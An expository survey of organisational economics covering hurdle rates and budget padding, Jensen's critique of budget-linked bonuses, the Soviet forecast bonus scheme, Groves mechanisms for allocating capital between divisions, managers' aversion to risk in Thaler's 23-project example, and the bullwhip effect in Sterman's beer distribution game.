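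An investment of 90 that brings in 112 earns about 24 percent. The policy therefore in effect requires a minimum return, or hurdle rate, of 24 percent, and it excludes a project that would earn 14 percent even though capital costs 12 percent. Antle and Eppen use this result to explain why firms often announce hurdle rates well above their cost of capital.

Headquarters gains nothing by asking managers for the true cost and paying only that, because they would all answer 90. It therefore gives every approved project the same budget. It also has to keep to the rule when a project really does need 98, even though approving it would bring in 2, because once managers expect exceptions, they will all ask for 98.

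Later work changes some of this simple model's conclusions. *Selection from Many Investments with Managerial Private Information* (Antle, Bogetoft and Stark, 1999) considers a manager with several projects, of which the firm can carry out only one. Headquarters can set a cost target for each project, choose the one with the lowest reported cost relative to its target, and fund it at the target. *The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) finds that private information can lead a firm to invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it is not.

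Baiman and his co-authors looked at research projects, which headquarters can stop halfway. A manager enjoys lavish offices only while the project lasts, so the threat of cancellation makes padding the budget less attractive. They found that headquarters should commit in advance to finishing some projects that are no longer worthwhile and dropping others that still are, depending on the cost the manager first reported. They also cite a 1995 survey in which individual firms used several hurdle rates, some above their cost of capital and some below.

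Slack can also be useful because it gives managers a reason to look for better projects. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues point out in *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* that the standard model leaves out the work of finding a good project. In their example, a manager who expects a budget of 90 has a reason to look for a way to do the job for 85. If headquarters could learn the true cost before it set the budget, it would grant only 85, and the manager would stop looking. This is the same hold-up problem that discouraged the supplying division from buying a better machine. Arya and colleagues show that headquarters can sometimes do better with accounts that arrive late and lack detail, because it then cannot take away the manager's reward.

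### Bonuses that depend on the budget

Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that budgets do more harm when a manager's pay depends on meeting them. At one company he describes, the finance and strategy chiefs worked backwards in May from Wall Street's estimates to a profit target. In June, the heads of the main business units submitted forecasts that they were confident of beating, though "not so ridiculous as to infuriate the CEO". The forecasts added up to much less than the target, so in July the chief executive and the unit heads bargained over how to divide the gap, and the better negotiators took on smaller shares.

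Managers spent much of their remaining effort moving costs around. Up to 60 percent of a unit's expenses came from other departments, so managers could gain more by negotiating down a colleague's charges than by increasing sales. They rarely agreed to pay for shared projects, and the company ended up with 14 incompatible e-mail systems. For five years, one division argued that it needed a lower profit target because of a necessary security project. Headquarters refused each time, and the division never started the project. In 1998 the division lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the project could have prevented.

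Over five years, the company met its target for net income but missed its targets for revenue and expenses by at least 10 percent. When revenue fell short, managers usually cut research and investment to meet the net income target, and they received their bonuses.

Jensen attributes much of this behaviour to the shape of the bonus. A typical plan pays no bonus until a manager reaches 80 percent of the budget target, then a lump sum, then more as results improve, and nothing extra beyond 120 percent. A manager just below 80 percent will pull profit forward from next year. Managers at one heavy equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them at great expense in a warehouse near the customer, to record the sale in time. A manager far below 80 percent pushes profit into next year, since this year's bonus is already lost. A manager near 120 percent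 also has reason to delay profit, since results above that level earn no extra bonus.

Headquarters cannot fix this with a bonus that rises more and more steeply as results improve. In Jensen's example, a manager who meets the budget every year gets a bonus of $12,000 a year. A manager who can shift results so that they alternate between 80 and 120 percent of the budget gets bonuses of $10,000 and $20,000. That averages $15,000 a year, so the firm pays more for results that are no better and are harder to plan around.

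Jensen proposes a bonus that rises in a straight line with results and does not depend on the budget. If a manager earns 0.4 for every unit sold, whatever the target, the manager gains nothing from a low target or from moving a sale from January to December. The manager still gains by inventing sales, so the firm still needs auditors.

Jensen thinks such changes could raise productivity by 50 to 100 percent where budget gaming is common. His evidence is thin and comes mainly from Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded how lathe operators held back their output. Roy estimated in 1952 that ending the practice would raise output by 33 to 150 percent. Divisional managers may behave quite differently from lathe operators on piece rates, and Jensen knew of no good estimate of the total cost of budget gaming. He also cites evidence that people game targets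 even when no money depends on them, so straight-line pay might not end the gaming.

### The Soviet bonus scheme

Another weakness of straight-line pay is that it gives managers no reason to forecast carefully, even though it removes their reason to lie about next year's output. Jensen describes a sales vice president at a beverage company who deliberately forecast low demand, and as a result the whole region ran out of its main product during a holiday season. Straight-line pay would have removed the vice president's reason to forecast low without rewarding a careful forecast.

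The Soviet Union tried to pay for good forecasts. Before 1971, planners set each enterprise a target and a bonus for meeting it, so managers gained by persuading the planners that their enterprises could produce very little. Under the 1971 reform, the enterprise chose its own target, and a higher target brought a higher bonus. Weitzman analyzed the scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) and suggested that companies with several divisions might use it too.

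The planners first announce a tentative target T, a bonus B for meeting it, and three rates, a, b and c. The manager then replaces T with a forecast F. At the end of the year, when output turns out to be Y, the enterprise receives

B + b(F − T) + a(Y − F) if output is at or above the forecast,

B + b(F − T) − c(F − Y) if output is below it.

The scheme works only if a is less than b and b is less than c. Soviet instructions required a to be at least 30 percent below b and c to be at least 30 percent above b.

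Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.4 and c is 0.6, and a tentative target of 80 carries a bonus of 32. The division earns 0.4 for every unit it forecasts, gains 0.2 for each unit it produces above the forecast, and loses 0.6 for each unit it falls short. A division that can produce exactly 100 units earns the largest bonus by forecasting 100.

| Forecast | Bonus for the forecast | Adjustment at the end of the year | Total |
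|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 20 extra units, +4 | 36 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 120 | 48 | 20 units short, −12 | 36 |

Now let the manager be unsure, and think that output could be anything from 80 to 120, with every amount equally likely. If output ends up above the forecast, one more unit in the forecast would have gained 0.2, because that unit earns 0.4 instead of 0.2. If output ends up below it, the extra unit loses 0.2, because it earns 0.4 and then costs 0.6. The manager should raise the forecast until the two outcomes are equally likely, which happens at 100. Weitzman showed that, in general, the chance of meeting the best forecast is

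(c − b)/(c − a).

If headquarters raises c to 1, this chance becomes 0.6/0.8, or three in four, and the manager forecasts 90. A manager who dislikes risk forecasts less than the formula implies. Managers can also work harder to meet a forecast. With c at 0.6, a manager will make up a shortfall if the effort costs less than 0.6 per unit.

Headquarters can therefore choose how cautious the forecasts will be. Weitzman recommended setting b in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, a to the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and c to the cost of an unexpected shortage. For a part that many other factories need, c should be high. He saw no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analyzed the rates.

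The scheme brings back the kind of kink that Jensen wants to remove. A manager who forecasts 100 units and then finds that the division can make 110 earns only 2 for the extra ten this year, but would earn 4 by storing them and including them in next year's forecast. A division that is falling short has the opposite incentive, to borrow output from next year.

Weitzman himself pointed out a more serious difficulty, that planners tend to raise targets after a success. Suppose they keep the bonus at 32 but base the next tentative target on what the division last made. A division that made 100 will then receive 32 for making 100 again, while one that held back and made 90 will receive 36 for making 100. The Soviet rules were meant to fix tentative targets for a whole five-year plan, which Weitzman thought would make the problem much less acute. Fixing them would help less if planners based the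 next plan's targets mainly on the final year's output. A manager who held back ten units that year would lose 4 once and gain 4 in each of the next five years.

*The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) extended the analysis to two periods to study how enterprises respond when planners adjust targets in this way. Evidence from practice is scarce. Grigoriadis states in university lecture slides that the scheme did not work because planners raised the target in the next period. Weitzman, writing while enterprises were still adopting the scheme, mentioned scattered reports that some had trouble understanding it.

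### Crediting each division with the others' profits

The Soviet scheme can give headquarters a good forecast of what a division will make with the resources it already has, but it does not show which division should get a new machine. If the machine goes to the division with the highest forecast, every division has a reason to exaggerate its forecast and accept the penalty later.

Suppose a new machine is worth 70 to division A and 50 to division B, and headquarters knows neither figure. It asks both and gives the machine to the division that reports the higher value. If the machine is free, both will exaggerate. If the winner has to pay the amount it reported, A will try to report just over 50, and may guess too low and lose the machine to B.

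*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) shows how headquarters can give divisions a reason to report honestly. Headquarters judges each division by its own profit plus the profit that the others report. In this example, a division that doesn't get the machine reports no profit from it.

| Who gets the machine | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 + 0 = 70 | 0 + 70 = 70 |
| B | 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 + 0 = 50 |

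Both divisions now want A to have the machine. A can get it with an honest report, so it doesn't need to exaggerate. B could get the machine by reporting 80, but its score would then fall from 70 to 50.

A does best by reporting honestly, even if it knows nothing about B. If the machine is worth v to A, and B reports r, A scores v if it wins and r if it loses. A therefore wants to win when v is greater than r and to lose when v is smaller. If A reports v, headquarters will arrange that. This is true for any r, so A's best report is the same whether or not B is honest.

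The scores add up to 140, although the machine earns only 70. Headquarters can subtract an amount from each division's score without changing anyone's incentives, as long as the amount does not depend on that division's own report. *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) proposes a version in which a division pays only for the effect of its own report. A's report takes the machine away from B, which would have earned 50, so headquarters judges A by 70 − 50 = 20. B's report changes nothing, so headquarters judges B by its own profit from the machine, which is zero. A pays for its spillover, just as production paid 150 for long runs in the firm with two departments, but here headquarters learns the size of the charge from B, which bears the cost.

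A firm could instead pay both managers a share of its actual total profit. Each would then report honestly if the other did. But if B claimed 90, A would do best to claim even more, because the machine is worth more to A. Under the Groves scheme, A would still report 70. B would win the machine, earn 50 and pay 70, ending up with −20 instead of the zero it would get by reporting honestly. The scheme makes lying unprofitable, but if B lies anyway, the firm still earns 20 less than it could have. Unlike under profit sharing, A's score also does not suffer if B's manager later runs B badly.

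The proof has limits that matter in a real firm. It applies to what Groves called a conglomerate, whose divisions affect one another only through headquarters' decisions. It also covers only a single decision. If a manager admits that a machine is worth 70, headquarters may add 70 to next year's profit target, which would again give the manager a reason to understate the machine's value.

Groves also assumed that managers choose their reports separately. If they collude, the scheme can fail badly. Suppose headquarters is considering a research project that costs 100 and would be worth 30 to each of two divisions. If both managers report honestly, headquarters rejects the project. If only one exaggerates and claims 110, headquarters approves it but charges that division 70, which is the project's cost minus the 30 reported by the other division. But if both claim 110, either claim alone would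 justify the project, so neither report changes the decision and neither division pays anything. The firm then loses 40 on the project, even though each division gains 30.

The payments also do not balance. In the machine example, headquarters collects 50 from A. If it passes the 50 on to B as compensation, B will want A's charge to be as high as possible and will report just under 70 instead of 50. Headquarters therefore has to send the money somewhere that does not depend on B's report. Groves thought this unimportant, because headquarters can treat the scores as indicators of success rather than cash. But for the scheme to work, a manager who receives only a score has to believe it will affect a bonus or promotion.

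Effort is another problem, because Groves and Loeb left shirking out of their analysis. Suppose A can earn 70 with the machine only if its manager works much harder, and the manager would need 30 to make up for the extra work. Winning the machine is then worth 40 to the manager, who reports 40, so headquarters gives it to B and the firm earns 50 instead of 70. This is the right decision if the firm counts the manager's effort as a cost, but the owners may not count it. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* proves that a reinterpreted version of the scheme still works in a case without uncertainty, with headquarters implicitly counting effort as a cost. Profit sharing generally fails when managers dislike effort.

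A firm that pays managers only a small fraction of their scores makes the effort problem worse. In theory, any positive fraction is enough to make honest reporting the manager's best choice, because an honest report takes no extra effort. But 1 percent of a gain of 70 will not persuade a manager to do extra work that they would need at least 30 to take on. *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope* (2006) presents a more general version of this conflict. Merging two firms makes it easier to move resources to where they are most useful, but top management then needs information from the division managers, and the merged firm gives them weaker incentives to work.

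### How firms divide capital in practice

The best recent evidence comes from a survey of chief financial officers by Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, reported in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (2022; published in *Management Science* in 2025). In April 2010 they sent a questionnaire to 992 companies in 11 Western European countries, each with sales of at least €10 million and business in at least two industries. They received 115 complete replies, a response rate of 11.6 percent.

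Many of the finance chiefs reported that divisions bias their investment plans and financial projections to win a larger share of the budget. Nearly all the firms require central approval for major investments. The most important other measures included inflated hurdle rates, pay linked to the profit of the whole firm, and reliance on figures that are easy to verify. The firms inflated hurdle rates to correct for misreporting, which is close to Antle and Eppen's explanation. As in the example, a high rate also excludes honest proposals that would earn more than the cost of capital.

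But on average, about 40 percent of capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. Hoang and colleagues found signs that firms compromise between using what divisions know and preventing managers from building empires. When top managers decide centrally, they rely heavily on their knowledge of strategy and their opinion of the division's manager. If headquarters distrusts a division enough, it tends to limit the division's investment to the cash the division generates. This prevents waste, but a promising young division with little cash may get almost nothing.

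The survey also found that firms often divide capital more evenly than financial criteria would suggest. *Commentary on "The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms"* (2025), by an author with experience as a chief executive, notes that half of the finance chiefs admitted to this "corporate socialism", and that they relied less on economic measures the longer they had been in the job. The most important reason they gave was that people read an allocation as a sign of what headquarters thinks of a division. If a division gets much less than the others, the division, its customers and its investors may conclude that headquarters has given up on it.

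These answers show what finance chiefs believe, which may differ from what divisions do. A finance chief at headquarters may blame divisions for forecasts that were only unlucky. Their admission of uneven treatment is more credible because they are criticizing their own decisions. The replies also date from 2010, shortly after a financial crisis, but only 30 percent of the respondents thought their firms had trouble raising capital in normal times. A shortage of money therefore cannot be the main reason most of these firms limit what divisions can spend.

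Estimates from company data also suggest that weak divisions get too much. *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation* fits a model to diversified conglomerates and finds that they fund the weaker division as if it were 12 percent more productive than it is, and the stronger one as if it were 9 percent less productive. These figures depend on what counts as the right allocation in the model. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) argues that a firm should consider a division's risk as well as its productivity when outside finance is expensive. Some of the apparent misallocation may therefore be money sent to safer divisions.

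Dividing capital internally is more valuable when outside capital is scarce. In the conglomerate study, the cost of outside funds quadruples during extreme market stress, and a simulation of the 2007–2008 crisis suggests that better internal allocation offset 16 to 30 percent of the stress, compared with firms that had no internal capital market. Competition may also improve the allocation. *Misallocation within Firms*, by Doerr, Marin and colleagues, found that US companies facing more competition from the growth of Chinese imports had a smaller conglomerate discount. This discount is the amount by which investors value a diversified company below a comparable set of separate businesses. The paper interprets the result as a sign that competition leaves managers less room to build empires with the firm's capital.

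## Division managers who each turn down a good risk

Division managers often ask for more capital than they need, but they may also turn down a risky project that the firm would want. Enterprise Garage's *The "narrow framing" and "dumb principal" problem in corporate innovation* retells an example from the economist Richard Thaler's 2015 book *Misbehaving*. Thaler met the chief executive of a profitable print media company and 23 executives who each ran an independent division. He asked the executives to imagine that their division could make an investment with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three would accept it. Thaler then asked the chief executive how many of the 23 projects the company should undertake if the success of one did not affect the success of another. The chief executive wanted all of them.

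### Twenty-three independent projects

Each project has an expected gain of $0.5 million (half of $2 million minus half of $1 million). The expected gain for all 23 is $11.5 million, and the 20 refusals would cost the company $10 million of it.

If W projects succeed, the company gains 2W million dollars and loses 23 − W million, for a net result of 3W − 23 million. It loses money overall only if seven or fewer succeed. The 23 projects can turn out in 2²³, or 8,388,608, equally likely ways, and 390,656 of these have seven or fewer successes, so the chance of an overall loss is about 4.7 percent.

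Each division still has an even chance of losing $1 million. The company is much less likely to lose money overall because gains in some divisions will usually outweigh losses in others.

### Projects that fail together

This calculation assumes the projects are independent. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) recommend that companies ignore most small and medium risks, but warn that a hundred bets on the same coin flip add up to a huge risk.

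Suppose a collapse in print advertising would make all 23 projects fail. In the table, each project still has a 50 percent chance of success overall, so its chance is higher than 50 percent if no collapse occurs.

| Chance of a collapse | Each project's chance of success without a collapse | Chance of an overall loss | Chance of losing all $23 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.7% | 1 in 8 million |
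| 10% | 56% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The expected gain is $11.5 million in every row, and each division head faces the same even bet. But when the chance of a collapse is 20 percent, the correlation between any two projects is 0.25, and 23 projects spread risk only about as well as 3.5 independent ones. (In general, n projects with correlation ρ between each pair spread risk as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.) A company that can easily afford to lose $23 million should still accept all the projects, but one that the loss would bankrupt should accept fewer. A division head can't tell from a single project which kind of company this is.

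### Whose tolerance for risk?

Decision analysts often describe a person's attitude to risk with a single number, the risk tolerance R. In a common version, an outcome of x scores 1 − e^(−x/R), and the decision maker accepts a project if its average score is above zero. Someone with a large R decides almost entirely by expected value. The project in Thaler's question passes this test only if R is at least about $2.1 million.

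*Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2022) reports a rule of thumb from a study of oil exploration that sets a unit's risk tolerance at about a quarter of its annual budget. By this rule, a division with an $8 million budget has a tolerance of $2 million and should refuse the project. A company with 23 such divisions has a budget of $184 million and a tolerance of $46 million. The company would value the 23 independent projects at about $10.9 million, only slightly below their expected gain. But every division, applying the rule correctly, would refuse its project, and the company would lose all of that value.

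The company should accept the 23 projects because it can bear much larger losses than any one division can. Pooling the projects is not enough by itself. Under the same formula, a company with a risk tolerance of only $2 million would refuse all 23 together, because it would give great weight to the small chance of losing $10 million or $20 million.

Managers also differ in their attitudes to risk. In 1966 Ralph Swalm published a study of managers' utilities, the values they place on different gains and losses. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* cites it and a 1968 study by Spetzler as evidence that these values often vary considerably within the same firm. Harvey's *A Prescriptive Model for Averse-Prone Risk Attitudes* lists Swalm's study among the research on another common pattern, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

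Such differences are expensive even if nobody is too cautious on average. Rabin and Bazerman give an example with two decisions. The first is a choice between a certain profit of $70 million and an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. The second is whether to invest $6 million for an even chance of getting back $16 million or nothing. Taking only the first risk leaves the company with $64 million or $78 million. Taking only the second is better, because it leaves the company with an even chance of $64 million or $80 million. If two divisions made these decisions separately, neither would see that the company could gain by taking the second risk instead of the first.

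Rabin and Bazerman think this happens often, because salespeople want to book a sale even if the customer may not pay, while lawyers see their job as preventing losses. They also warn against balancing a reckless department with a timid one, because the company then loses money on both and may keep most of the risk.

### Isolated decisions or fear of blame

Kahneman and Lovallo offered one explanation for why the 20 executives refused in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people tend to treat each decision as unique and isolate it from later opportunities, so they overlook how much the risks would offset one another and are too cautious.

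Experiments show that people misjudge repeated bets. Rabin and Bazerman describe a coin flip that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague in 1963, in which the colleague would win $200 or lose $100. He refused one bet but said he would accept 100. The chance of losing money on 100 such bets is about 1 in 2,300 (Rabin and Bazerman put it at 1 in 700). Yet when Benartzi and Thaler asked undergraduates about the same bets, 77 percent would accept one and only 50 percent would accept 100.

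In another of their experiments, undergraduates could play 150 small gambles for real money, with an average total gain of $6 and a 1 in 300 chance of losing money overall. Only 49 percent accepted. On average, the students thought the chance of an overall loss was one in four. When the researchers showed them a picture of the possible totals, 90 percent accepted. These students had no employer who might punish them for losing, so people can be too cautious even when they don't fear blame.

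The executives gave Thaler a different explanation, according to Enterprise Garage. They said that a successful project might bring them a pat on the back or a bonus of at most three months' salary, but they would lose their jobs if it failed. If losing the job costs a manager a year's salary, the manager should accept a project only if its chance of success is at least 80 percent. The company gains on average from any project with a chance of success above one in three. Sensible managers would therefore refuse every project whose chance falls between those two figures, even if they understood the statistics.

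Blame can make managers turn down good risks even if nobody gets fired. In Rasmusen's model, a company pays a manager according to its estimate of the manager's ability. The manager vetoes too many projects because a project might reveal low ability. Rabin and Bazerman recall the old saying that nobody was ever fired for buying an IBM computer. An employee who expected punishment for choosing a cheap brand that failed, but not for overpaying IBM, had a good reason to overpay.

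Thaler's meeting cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers. The chief executive could see all 23 projects and was also unlikely to lose the job over one failure. A company could test the explanations by changing one condition at a time.

| Change | If managers consider projects in isolation | If managers fear blame |
|---|---|---|
| Show each manager the possible totals for all 23 projects | More accept | No change |
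| Guarantee that a failed project will not harm the manager's career | No change | More accept |
| Judge each manager only on the total from many projects | More accept | More accept |

The last change might be a good policy but would be a poor test. The second change works as a test only if managers believe the guarantee.

Surveys show that caution is common, but not why. *A bias against investment?* (Koller, Lovallo and Williams, 2011) reports on a February 2011 survey of 1,586 executives from 90 countries by McKinsey, a consultancy. About two-thirds thought their companies invested too little in product development. The survey also described an investment that might lose $100 million or gain $400 million. Most respondents would accept only a 1 to 20 percent chance of loss, although the researchers calculated that the investment was worth making even with a 75 percent chance of loss. Respondents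 were just as cautious when the figures were $10 million and $40 million.

The smaller investment is easier for a company to afford, so concern for the company's survival doesn't easily explain why managers would be equally cautious about both. A manager who would be fired for either failure would be equally cautious, and one who looks at each investment alone might be too. Koller and colleagues attribute much of the underinvestment to bias. Of the respondents who had noticed no common decision biases at their company, 44 percent said it had passed up investments that would have helped, compared with 58 percent of those who had noticed three or more. This is weak evidence that bias was the cause, because someone who regrets a missed investment may then blame it on a bias.

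Behaviour at work is more informative. Bhargava and Hyde (2023) studied 20,133 employees at 18 large North American firms, in a program that rewarded them only if they met a goal they had chosen. Nearly half chose a goal lower than the one with the highest expected reward, and they lost an average of 46 percent of their potential rewards as a result. The employees were overconfident about their productivity, which should have led them to choose higher goals, and plausible risk preferences could not explain their choices either. If employees who missed a goal lost only the reward, fear of blame cannot explain this caution. But employees setting personal goals may behave differently from executives with a division to protect.

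Both explanations assume that managers pay attention to the odds, but March and Shapira concluded in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates. If so, telling a division head that the chance of an overall loss is 4.7 percent may change little, even if they have nothing to fear from a failure.

### Pooling projects and judging managers differently

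Headquarters can collect all the proposals and decide on them together. This deals with the problem of managers deciding in isolation, since headquarters sees the total, but it does little about blame. A manager who may lose their job if a project fails has no reason to propose it, and headquarters cannot approve a project it never hears about. Headquarters could order all 23 divisions to go ahead, but Enterprise Garage points out that managers who fear punishment tend to hide problems and keep a failing project going.

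Another remedy is to judge managers on many projects at once. Ten independent projects like Thaler's have a 17 percent chance of an overall loss, so a manager who needs an 80 percent chance of success would refuse each one alone but accept all ten together. However, a division head who gets one such project every two years would need 20 years to get ten, and Rabin and Bazerman acknowledge that many employees never make a large number of important decisions. Headquarters could instead pay every division head according to the total from all 23 divisions, but each would then have little reason to make their own project succeed.

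If a manager has only one project, headquarters has to judge the decision separately from its result. Rabin and Bazerman give the example of spending $100,000 for a 20 percent chance of getting back $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, but four times out of five the manager will have to explain a failure. Rabin and Bazerman advise companies to reward such decisions even when the project fails.

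Headquarters may find this hard to do years later. In *Debiasing the corporation*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Thaler describes chief executives who approve a gamble and, when it fails, remember that they never liked it. He recommends writing down the goals and assumptions when making the decision, for example that no competitor has a similar product on the way. If a competitor then launches one, the record shows that the chief executive had accepted the same assumption.

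A record does not prove that the manager's estimates were honest, and protection from blame can lead a manager to invest too much. In the model Rasmusen describes, this happens when a manager's pay can never fall, unless headquarters rations capital. Headquarters therefore has to check the estimates before it promises to forgive a failure.

It can also set one policy on risk for the whole company. Rabin and Bazerman would have every unit choose by expected value, except when a loss could threaten the firm or when several risks are likely to go wrong together. This would correct the oil companies' rule of thumb, which makes a project's value depend on the size of the division that finds it. But the policy should not simply copy senior managers' preferences. *Characterizing Risk Attitudes of Industrial Managers* (2010) found that superiors were more averse to risk than their subordinates, the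 reverse of what happened at Thaler's meeting.

A bolder policy also requires accurate forecasts. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people who are too timid about risk are often too optimistic about their plans, because they imagine how a project should go and neglect how similar ones went. Suppose the true chance of success for each of the 23 projects is 35 percent instead of 50. The expected total falls from $11.5 million to $1.15 million, and the chance of an overall loss rises from 4.7 to 41 percent. At 30 percent, the company should expect to lose $2.3 million. The managers' excessive caution may have been offsetting their optimism, so a company that removes only the caution could end up worse off.

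### When every division stays within its limit

The opposite failure occurs when each division takes a risk that is reasonable by itself but the company's total risk is too large. Suppose the print company could survive losing at most $10 million, and headquarters lets each division risk up to $1 million, a limit they all respect. If the 23 projects are independent, the chance of losing more than $10 million is about 1 in 770. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that an advertising collapse ruins them all, the chance of losing that much is also 1 in 5.

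The company's capacity to absorb losses is a shared scarce resource, like the hours on the workshops' press. But it is harder to ration, because the amount a project uses depends on the other projects. A common measure of risk is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected result. When the projects are independent, the 23rd project adds the same variance to the total as the first. When the correlation between each pair is 0.25, it adds twelve times as much. The manager of that project sees the same even bet in either case, so the extra risk is a spillover that does not appear in the division's own figures.

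A limit on each division therefore cannot control the total unless it is so low that it stops most good projects. Headquarters also needs a limit on each shared cause of failure. If the print company can survive a loss of $10 million, it should accept at most ten projects that would all fail in an advertising collapse, and it can look for others that don't depend on advertising. Headquarters has to ask every division what would make its project fail, since no division knows how many others would give the same answer.

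Units take even more risk when somebody else pays for the worst losses. Rabin and Bazerman describe an insurer that has a second insurer to pay any part of a claim above $5 million. A claimant will settle for $5 million, while a trial would cost $6 million on average and could cost as much as $20 million. The first insurer can't lose more than $5 million at trial, so it has no reason to settle, even though settling would save the two insurers $1 million on average. A division has the same reason to gamble if headquarters covers its losses beyond a certain point.

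Estimates of extreme losses are also unreliable. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Thaler cites a regular Duke University survey that asked finance chiefs to forecast the US stock market's return over the next year. Their ranges were supposed to contain the actual return 80 percent of the time, but over a decade they did so only a third of the time. For a period before the financial crisis, the median worst case was a return of zero. If headquarters set its limits from such forecasts, it would allow far too much risk. It is safer to add up what the company would lose if all the projects that share a cause of failure failed at once, which does not require estimating how likely that is.

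## A supply chain whose members share a goal but not information

The division heads at the print company had their own jobs to protect, so what was best for them differed from what was best for the company. The beer distribution game, which MIT has used to teach management since about 1960, removes that difference. Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory that supply one brand of beer, and together they must keep the team's total cost as low as possible.

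Customers buy from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week, players decide only how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in storage costs a player $0.50 a week, and a case owed but not delivered costs $1. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

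A retailer who places a huge order raises the other players' costs, a spillover the retailer has good reason to avoid. In the best-known experiment with the game, each player bet $1 and the team with the lowest total cost won the whole pot, so nobody gained by pushing costs onto a teammate.

### Beer already on the way

Sterman collected the 48 games in that experiment over four years and reported them in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987) and in a 1989 journal article. The players ranged from MIT undergraduates to senior executives of a computer firm. They kept their own records by hand, and Sterman dropped the games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 teams, or 44 players in all. The worst-played games were slightly more likely to contain such errors, so the remaining teams were probably a little better than average.

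Customer demand changed only once, rising from 4 cases a week to 8 in the fifth week, yet the teams' average cost was $2,028. Sterman also simulated a team whose four members had no more information than the human players and all followed one simple ordering rule, with the best settings for the game. That team's cost was $204.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
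| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Average cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Cost in the simulation | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

The swings grow from customer to factory, which managers call the bullwhip effect. Teams first ran out of beer and then had far too much. On average, a player's backlog peaked at 35 cases, and their inventory later peaked at 40.

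Sterman found that a simple formula explained about 71 percent of the variation in a typical player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order).

Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. In the simulation, the best value of both was 1. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 had a β above two-thirds.

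Sterman compares a player who ignores the beer on order to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. If delivery takes three weeks, a player who is 12 cases short and orders 12 each week until they arrive will receive 36. One factory player who ignored the beer on order entirely (β = 0) brewed up to 50 cases a week and ended up with 69 in storage when the distributor was ordering about five a week. Another factory player took all the beer on order into account, and the factory's output varied less than the orders it received, even though that team's distributor was more erratic.

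After the game, most players who had not seen customer demand drew it as a wave that rose steeply and then collapsed. They blamed the customers for their results and thought better forecasts would have helped. But the players had created the wave themselves, and a perfect forecast would not have stopped a player who ignored the beer already on order from ordering too much.

The simulated team did ten times better with no more information, so a lack of information cannot by itself explain the human teams' costs. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Sterman chose the rule's settings knowing how demand would change. The simulated members' partners also all followed the same steady rule, while a human player had to guess what three other people would do.

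### How the swings grow without a mistake

Orders can swing widely even if every member accounts for the beer it has ordered but not yet received. Suppose each member wants two weeks' demand in storage or on the way, and expects future demand to equal the latest order it received. It should then order the latest demand plus twice the change from the week before. For simplicity, suppose also that orders pass up the chain within the week.

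When customer demand rises from 4 to 8 cases, the retailer orders 8 + 2 × 4 = 16. This is sensible, because eight of the cases replace what it sold and the other eight raise its stock to the new level. But the wholesaler sees demand jump from 4 to 16 and orders 16 + 2 × 12 = 40. The distributor then sees a jump from 4 to 40 and orders 112, and the factory brews 328, so the increase over the original 4 triples at each step.

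The chain now contains 352 cases, whereas two weeks' demand at each of the four positions would total 64. If the members use up their surplus before they order again, the factory will brew nothing for 36 weeks.

If all four members could see that customers were buying 8 cases a week, each would add only 8 to its stock. The orders up the chain would then be 16, 24 and 32, and the factory would brew 40. That is still five times what customers bought, because all four stocks would grow at once. A single planner could spread the growth over several weeks.

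Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, proved that even a retailer who minimizes its own costs perfectly will order in this way. In their model, a fraction ρ of any rise in demand carries over to the next period, and deliveries take v periods. If the retailer can return surplus stock free of charge, its best order is the latest demand plus

ρ(1 − ρᵛ⁺¹)/(1 − ρ)

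times the latest change in demand. If deliveries take one period and changes are almost permanent, this multiple is close to the 2 in the example. If half of each rise carries over, the variance of the retailer's orders is 1.75 times that of its sales when delivery is immediate, and 2.64 times when delivery takes two periods.

### Four causes, all of them rational

Lee and colleagues identified four causes of the bullwhip effect, and the first is this habit of treating orders as a forecast. They started from a case with no bullwhip effect, in which members do not use past demand to forecast, supply is unlimited, placing an order costs nothing and the price never changes. A member then does best by reordering exactly what it sold. Each of the four causes results from removing one of these conditions.

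When supply is limited, buyers exaggerate their orders. Suppose two retailers each want 50 cases, but the factory has only 80 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 50, each gets 40. A retailer that orders 75 while the other orders 50 gets 48. If both order 100, each still gets 40, but the factory receives orders for 200 cases and may expand to meet demand that does not exist.

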